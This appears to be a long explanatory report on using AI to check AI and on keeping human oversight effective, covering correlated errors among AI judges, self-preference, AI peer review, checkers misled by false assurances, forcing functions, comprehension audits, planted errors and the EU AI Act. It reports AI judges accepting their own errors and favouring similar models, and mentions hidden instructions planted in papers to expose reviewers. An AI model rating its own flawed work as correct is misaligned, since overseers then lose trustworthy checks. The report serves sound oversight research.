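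Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

These models are now old, and the 60 per cent doesn't measure how often a checker misses an error. The researchers tested that more directly by using one model's answers to mark the other models' answers. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

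Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and compared the choices with reference labels. Each model was right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they fell on exactly the same pairs. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

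n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Three judges with an average correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. The researchers also made ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two kinds of prompt. Those ten had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

The same correlation shows how likely one judge is to repeat another's mistake. If each judge is wrong on a fraction p of the pairs, the second will be wrong on a fraction p + ρ(1 − p) of the pairs the first gets wrong. With p at 0.08 and ρ at 0.56, this is about 60 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for independent judges. The invented 60 per cent in the worked example is therefore plausible, although it concerns a writer and a checker, whereas Hossain and colleagues compared judges with one another. Their correlation may also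 be too high, because if some reference labels are wrong, accurate judges will all appear to be wrong on those pairs.

People share errors too, though apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on other questions.

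People can also get the same questions wrong as an AI because some questions are hard. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini, a majority vote of the participants was right on about 60 per cent of the questions that the model got right, but on only 29 per cent of those it got wrong. The worked example may therefore be too optimistic in assuming that the human misses 40 per cent of errors whoever made them. Unlike those participants, though, the manager has information that the model lacks.

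### Whether AI judges favour their own work

Researchers have suspected for some years that models rate their own output too highly, and the paper usually cited for this is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery and colleagues. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models also favour other models that make similar mistakes. A large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent for one of Meta's Llama models. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. Across nine judge models, answers from models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

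Self-preference is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may rate its own text highly because the text really is better. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only answers they knew to be wrong. They had six small models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge the wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote them. Each judgment used a new session, so the model had no record of having written the answer.

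All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models'. The odds of acceptance were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. For example, a model that accepted 60 per cent of other models' errors would accept about 78 per cent of its own if the odds were 2.3 times as high.

Even when a model answered the same question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79 per cent of the time. Asking a chatbot to "think again" in a new window may therefore produce the same mistake. But these were small models working on images, and larger ones may be better at finding their own errors in text.

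An AI judge can also favour machine-written text that it didn't write. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above AI-written ones, while a Qwen judge did the opposite. On the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, it gave reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 2,490 and the human reviews 310. The researchers suggest that the judge mistook fluency for quality. The manager could make the same mistake, but she can at least recognise a chatbot's style and discount it.

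### AI reviews of scientific papers

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI shouldn't write peer reviews, partly because a second AI review adds little to the first. They had AI systems review 60 ICLR 2026 papers and measured how similar the reviews were. AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did (0.88 compared with 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical). One stock question, beginning "how does the method handle", appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. No phrase of that kind appeared in the human reviews of even 1 per cent of the papers.

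AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. An editor who gets favourable reviews from three models may therefore learn little more than she would from one.

In ICLR's actual reviews, average human scores also predicted acceptance better than average AI scores. A randomly chosen accepted paper ranks above a randomly chosen rejected one about 82 per cent of the time on human scores and 71 per cent on AI scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Pangram classed only about a fifth of the reviews as AI-generated, so most papers probably had more human scores to average, and because the human scores helped to determine the decisions.

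Baumann and colleagues also had a language model reword the 60 papers without adding experiments, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Some of that increase may reflect clearer writing, which a human reviewer might reward too. But anyone who finds a rewording that raises a widely used model's scores can use it on every reviewer who relies on that model.

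Defenders of AI reviewing reply that human reviewers are also inconsistent and biased. Baumann and colleagues agree, citing an experiment at another conference in which a different set of reviewers would have changed the outcome for about half of the accepted papers. But they argue that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when an editor combines several reviews, whereas models trained in similar ways make the same ones.

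*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews did not favour papers written with AI help over human-written ones. But they gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality, so their scores are almost useless for deciding which papers to accept.

### Checkers that accept assurances

A checker may also fail because it accepts false information from another source. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with code that either contained a security flaw or had already been repaired. They gave eleven AI configurations notes from a program that analyses code without running it, and falsified some of them. False assurances described a missing safety check as present, and false alarms described an existing check as missing.

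False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that the models caught by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. These misses resemble the errors of omission in Skitka's experiments, where people overlooked a problem because an aid had given no warning. False alarms did no significant harm, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

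Telling the models to treat the notes as unproven didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao got better results by having the model verify each note separately and then showing it which notes were wrong. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was about half as large and not statistically significant.

Reports contain assurances too. If the haulage proposal stated that the 14 per cent came from last year's invoices, the manager's chatbot might accept this and be less critical of the figure. This is a guess, because Liu and Gao tested only code, but the manager can easily guard against it by attaching the invoices and asking the chatbot to recalculate the saving.

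### Errors that AI finds well

The best argument for using a second AI is that it finds many errors that people don't. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, of which human researchers confirmed 263. The papers' authors had missed all 263, and presumably the reviewers had too, although the researchers considered only about a third of them substantive.

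Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93, so the errors they missed were only partly correlated. The choice of system matters a great deal. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found 57 to 73 per cent of subtle planted errors, while two models trained to review machine-learning papers found under 3 per cent of all planted errors in that field.

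These studies don't include people doing the same task. Anthropic did compare its automated check with human testers, and the automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands. Li, who otherwise objects to AI reviews, agrees that finding errors is one of AI's strengths. Sometimes AI does better because it does work that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), several expert scientists praised AI reviewers for examining a paper's code, and one said this was the only way the AI had surpassed the human reviewers.

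However, planted errors are a poor test of independence. A researcher who changes a number in a finished paper creates an error that the writing model didn't make and perhaps wouldn't have made. In the worked example, such a test would measure the 20 per cent that the AI misses in general, but not the 60 per cent. Anthropic's vendor likewise inserted the dangerous commands, so that result doesn't show how well one model catches the mistakes another model makes.

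The mistakes that good models make may also be harder to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, three AI checkers all found errors from the weakest of three models more easily than errors from the stronger two.

### Using a different model or a new session

Some studies have tested models on errors that a model actually made. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solve 116 programming problems, then had each model review and correct both sets of solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code. Hidden tests determined how many of the final programs worked.

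| Who wrote the code | No review | Claude reviewed it | Codex reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own work considerably, so a model can catch many of its own errors when it reviews its work. Claude improved Codex's work slightly more. But Codex made Claude's work worse, breaking more correct programs than it repaired, even though the two models come from different companies. The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence. For someone with access to both models, the best option would have been to use Claude's code without a review, at about half the price of having Claude correct Codex.

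Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found a clearer benefit from using a different model as the checker. They measured how much more accurate the answers a checker accepted were than the full set of answers. If 60 per cent of a model's answers are right, and 75 per cent of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Checkers from a different model family produced the largest gains, and models checking themselves produced the smallest. The better models were at solving problems, the more likely they were to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

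Starting a new session with the same model may achieve much less. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in software, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Reviews in a new session scored hardly better than reviews in the original one. Two new sessions with the same model found 43 per cent of the errors, while one new session plus a review by a different model found 57 per cent. But that pairing did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may again have come from the second model's ability rather than its independence. Song also couldn't verify some records from the same-model sessions, which makes the comparison less reliable.

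### Objective tests and missing knowledge

Correlated errors matter less when something other than a model's opinion settles whether the work is right. If the checker runs a program to see whether it gives the correct total, or looks up a cited article to see whether it exists, it doesn't matter whether the checker shares the writer's style or habits. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from checking in mathematics and logic, where a checker can often work through each step.

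A test covers only what somebody thought to include, as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study showed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) therefore recommends writing down what a program must do before asking an AI to review it. In its small experiments with AI-written code, Claude caught all five bugs in one set every time, because any experienced programmer would have recognised them. When bugs depended on unstated knowledge of the business, Claude's detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. In one case, it objected to something else in all five attempts and declared the faulty code correct. Models from other companies showed the same range on bugs of this kind.

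Missing information is a separate problem from correlated errors, and a more independent AI doesn't necessarily solve it. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where someone had deleted information from a paper. The haulage report also omitted the Saturday deliveries. The manager could have asked five chatbots from five companies, and each would have assessed the same nine pages with no information about Saturdays. She could have used any of them, or a spreadsheet, to recalculate the 14 per cent from the invoices, but someone who knew the business had to supply the missing information.

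## What makes people judge for themselves again

The manager knew about the Saturday deliveries, so the haulage decision needed her judgment even if a second AI had checked every figure. Researchers have tested several ways of getting people to use their own judgment and proposed others. A remedy that works is also evidence about why people had stopped judging. People who start again after a short pause can't have lost the ability, while those who respond only to a penalty probably knew they weren't judging for themselves. The evidence covers how much people rely on an AI and how well they check its work, but none of these experiments measured whether people could detect machine-written text.

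### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person think at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Doctors already used such steps to avoid diagnostic errors when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on people working with an AI. The 199 participants, all in the United States, looked at pictures of meals online and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates in each meal with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, but in one picture out of four it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended removing something else.

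Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately removed the wrong ingredient it suggested 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the others. The others also removed the right ingredient more often, 27 per cent of the time compared with 8 per cent.

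People without AI got 49 per cent right on the same pictures, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the pictures, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). People in the forcing designs probably also rejected some good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers in which they removed the right ingredient and chose the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the other participants, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove.

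Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chooses software by user ratings could therefore end up with the version whose answers people check least.

The result is evidence against lost skill as an explanation, at least for these participants, because a brief interruption restored some of their accuracy. It fits the view that a finished answer stops people from working out their own. But it also fits the effort view, because people who have to wait 30 seconds anyway can think without losing any more time, so checking takes less extra effort.

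Newer experiments with language models have had mixed results. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, had 398 people write a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A second group began with a tutoring version that discussed the task, and could switch to the ordinary chatbot only after writing down a position and one argument for it. A third group also began with the tutor but didn't have to write anything before switching. Each person in that group could switch after the same delay as someone in the second group.

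Text copied word for word from the chatbot made up 47 per cent of the average essay in the group with immediate access, 27 per cent in the group that had to write first, and 25 per cent in the group with the delay. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so having to form a position first reduced copying no more than the delay did. Copying may also have fallen partly because people had less time to use the chatbot. In the delay group, 34 of 94 people handed in their essays without ever getting access to it.

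People who had to write first also sent more than twice as many messages to the AI as people with immediate access, but took less ready-made text from it.

Everyone then judged eight machine-written passages without AI help. Half of the passages misreported their sources or drew unjustified conclusions. The people who had written first were faster than the delay group and about as accurate. Across the experiment, participants identified only 779 of 1,592 flawed passages, or 49 per cent. Writing first may make later checking quicker, but Su and colleagues give little reason to think it makes people much better at finding flaws.

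In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for several office writing tasks. Before giving a verdict, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who imagined a changed step accepted it most often.

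That was the only significant difference in how often people accepted faulty work. Neither exercise differed significantly from no exercise, although according to the abstract, looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The paper is also inconsistent about accuracy. People who looked for assumptions were the most accurate group in the raw figures but the least accurate in an adjusted analysis. Participants thought imagining a changed step was the more helpful exercise.

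Extra steps can backfire. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse and mentions doctors who tire of repeated alerts.

In these experiments, the researchers built the extra step into the software. The manager's chatbot answers immediately, without making her decide anything first. She could still write "I'd expect to save 5 per cent at most" before pasting in the report. That would take a few seconds and give her a reason to question the 14 per cent.

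### Making a check cheaper

Under the checking rule, people check an AI's answer more when checking takes less effort. An explanation might help, but only if reading it is easier than doing the task from scratch. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses this idea to account for earlier experiments in which explanations made no difference.

When the researchers made the task harder, people who saw the AI's explanations used them, and over-relied on the AI less often than people who saw only its answers. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and relied on the AI more. A bonus for good performance also reduced over-reliance. In another part of the study, participants gave up money to have an AI's help on a harder task, or an AI whose explanations were easier to follow.

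This is the best experimental support for the view that delegating is a sensible use of effort. People who had simply stopped paying attention would have little reason to respond to how much effort a check takes. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is "at least, in part, a strategic choice", so other causes may also contribute.

A quicker check can also help when incentives are poor. A manager who bears a tenth of the loss from a bad haulage contract gains only $100 by spending $200 worth of time on the invoices. If the colleague had attached a spreadsheet that calculated the 14 per cent from the invoices, she could have checked it in $20 worth of time. Checking would then have been worthwhile even for her, provided that she caught as many errors.

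The format of an explanation matters for language models too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which radiologists made diagnoses with a model's help. Their accuracy was 7.2 per cent higher when the model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, they were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions. A reader can check each step of the reasoning, whereas with a list she has to do most of the reasoning herself. But *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

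Another way to save effort is to tell people which answers most need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, a much higher rate than a doctor would expect in practice. A random group of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating from three other companies' models for each recommendation. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored this group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's.

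This supports the effort view, because the doctors in both groups had the same knowledge, but those who could see where to use it did better. However, Qazi and colleagues gave them the test score and the traffic light together, so the separate effects are unknown. The light also depends on AI checkers, which often make the same mistakes. If all three models miss an error, the doctor sees a green light and has less reason to look for it.

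### Asking people to explain what they approved

A comprehension audit tests whether people understand the AI-written work they have accepted, whereas most audits examine a product or a process. Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI.

An auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains a model, and study it without telling the team. The team would then be called at short notice to a meeting like an oral examination, lasting about 90 minutes. They could use AI to find and display files, but not to help them answer. Someone on the team would need to explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and what process produced it, and show reasonable familiarity with the results. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts often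 don't know.

The auditor would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its permission to release anything. The team could appeal to a review board.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction f of all work would fail, and they pick n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

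1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25 per cent of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it would take 45 audits to have a 90 per cent chance. Auditing therefore works better in a company where many people have stopped reading the code than in one where only a few have.

Nobody has tried these audits yet. For a first pilot of at least 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of training the auditors and giving them access. An AI company could easily spare that much time, but it would be far too much for a haulage contract. The manager's director could get much of the benefit by asking her where the 14 per cent came from.

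Bodkin and colleagues discuss several objections. Teams might study just before the meeting, so the notice is short and the questions cover what they understood when they approved the work. Auditors who depend on the company for income might be lenient. Companies might also use a failed audit to blame an engineer for her superiors' decisions, so Bodkin and colleagues would forbid them from using it in performance reviews. That protection weakens the engineer's personal reason to prepare. The pressure would fall mainly on the team and its managers, who can't release their product after a failed audit.

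A pass wouldn't mean that the work was right either. A team could understand its experiment perfectly and still draw a bad conclusion from it, and under the proposed rules, errors of scientific judgment don't count as failures of understanding.

Audits could still help separate the explanations. If people started reading the code as soon as they knew an audit was possible, incentives would be the most likely reason they had stopped. If they tried to understand it and couldn't, they would probably have lost the skill or never had it. If they were confident and then surprised to fail, that would fit the view that people stop judging without noticing. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more faulty advice when they received pay and feedback, but the experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

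### Rotation, practice and planted errors

An employer can also change the working day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, shifts for long jobs, and rotation between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task. To preserve skill, they would have people regularly do the underlying work without AI and train them to recognise the errors AI typically makes. They would also bar people from giving approvals they benefit from, and remove targets that reward volume.

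They didn't test whether any of these measures work, and the support from other research is uneven. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which makes breaks a reasonable idea. Evidence for unaided practice comes from an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at finding faults than those who learned it without AI. These developers were learning something new, so the result doesn't show that experts need practice to keep a skill. The older research on automation found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

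Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, may be the most useful item on the list. An employer inserts a known mistake into the AI's output and records whether the reviewer finds it. If she misses it, she might get a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors also help employers estimate the chance that a check catches an error, which they need to apply the checking rule but seldom know. If a reviewer finds eight of 20 planted errors, her rate is about 40 per cent, although the estimate is rough with so few errors.

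Planted mistakes would have to resemble the ones AI makes, or the reviewer might learn to find only the planted kind. They would also have to recur, because finding a visible failure seems to make people careful only briefly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use it to judge performance, and that people may start trying to improve their measured results instead of their checking.

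A company could use planted errors to find out why its reviewers miss things. It could give some reviewers a day's rest and others several weeks of work without AI. If a day's rest restores their catch rate, they were tired, but if it takes weeks of work without AI, they had probably lost skill.

### Sanctions

ICML's organisers rejected 497 papers after hidden instructions exposed reviewers who had broken a ban on language models. They hoped that strong action would protect trust in the review process. It is too early to know whether reviewers will now judge more papers themselves, and a fall in the number caught wouldn't settle the question. The share of reviewers that a trap catches is

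u × v

where u is the share who delegate and v is the share of those people that the trap can expose. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of reviewers delegate and the trap exposes 5 per cent of them, so the conference catches 1 per cent of its reviewers. If it catches half as many the next year, delegation may have halved. But the same number of people may be delegating while half of those the trap would have caught have learned to remove the hidden text.

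Writing on argmin, Recht expects the second outcome and compares the policy with psychology's pursuit of fraud in the 2010s, which he thinks did not leave the field better off. He offers no data for either claim, but his prediction is plausible because removing hidden text takes much less effort than reviewing a paper. Colleagues also tend to trust people less after they disclose using AI, so penalties for delegating give people another reason to hide it.

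ICML could learn more by testing reviewers' judgment directly. An area chair could phone a random sample of reviewers and ask each to explain one criticism from their review. Reviewers who still used a chatbot but hid it would find that hard. If reviewers' explanations improved after the sanctions, that would support the incentive view. The only evidence for it at present is that hundreds of people broke a ban they had accepted, perhaps because they thought nobody would catch them.

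### Article 14 and Green's objection

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight of high-risk AI systems a legal duty. Bodkin and colleagues summarise it as requiring companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must stay alert to automation bias and be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and intervene in, override or reverse what the system does.

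The Act's high-risk uses include software that screens job applicants or grades students, but would normally exclude a haulage contract or a conference's peer review. The duties for high-risk uses don't apply yet, so nobody can measure what they achieve. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

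The duty to stay alert to automation bias is the least promising part, because the students in Skitka's study relied too much on an aid they knew could be wrong.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a deeper objection to such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't fulfil them, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Requiring a human overseer can then make matters worse, because officials can adopt a flawed system and point to the overseer as the safeguard, leaving the overseer to take the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

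Defenders of oversight reply that it fails when organisations set it up badly. Sterz and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Bodkin and colleagues quote, conclude that "a morally responsible oversight person with fitting intentions" is generally suited to reducing the risks of high-risk systems. Drawing on the same paper, Mitchell and colleagues say that overseers must want to do the job well, be competent, and work somewhere that rewards good oversight. An employee who signs 300 AI assessments a day meets few of these conditions, so her failures are weak evidence of what a better-placed person could do.

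The experiments partly support both sides. Pauses and clear explanations reduce over-reliance, so the design of oversight does matter. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people in the forcing designs still followed wrong advice almost half the time, even though the task was simple and they had nothing else to do. Green therefore seems right that those who rely on human oversight should have to show that it works. An employer could do this by planting errors and publishing how many its overseer catches. Defenders of oversight would have little reason to object, since they say it works under the right conditions.

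### The remedies compared

The measured effects below come from very different tasks, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing or deciding before seeing the AI's answer | People followed wrong advice 48% of the time instead of 64% | Up to 30 seconds per decision, and software that users find more complex | Stopping without noticing, though sensible effort also fits |
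| Writing down a position before the chatbot will write text | Copied text fell from 47% to 27% of the essay, but a delay alone did as well | More time writing, with no significant change in total time | Stopping without noticing, weakly |
| Answering questions about the AI's plan | No significant fall in acceptance of faulty work compared with no questions | An extra step before each verdict | None |
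| Explanations that are easy to check | Less over-reliance on hard tasks, more when explanations are hard to follow | Work for the designer, and a risk of false confidence | Sensible effort |
| Warnings from other AI models | Doctors' reasoning scored 7.6 points higher | Three more models, which may share an error | Sensible effort |
| Comprehension audits | None yet | About 1,000 auditor hours and 150 staff hours for a pilot | None yet, but audits could separate incentives from lost skill |
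| Breaks, rotation and unaided practice | None measured by those who propose them | Staff time and slower work | None yet, but practice would support lost skill if it worked |
| Sanctions | 506 reviewers caught, with an unknown effect on delegation | Checking each case by hand, and a motive to hide AI use | Incentives, if delegation falls |
| Legal duty of oversight | None yet, as the high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Compliance work, and possibly false reassurance | None |
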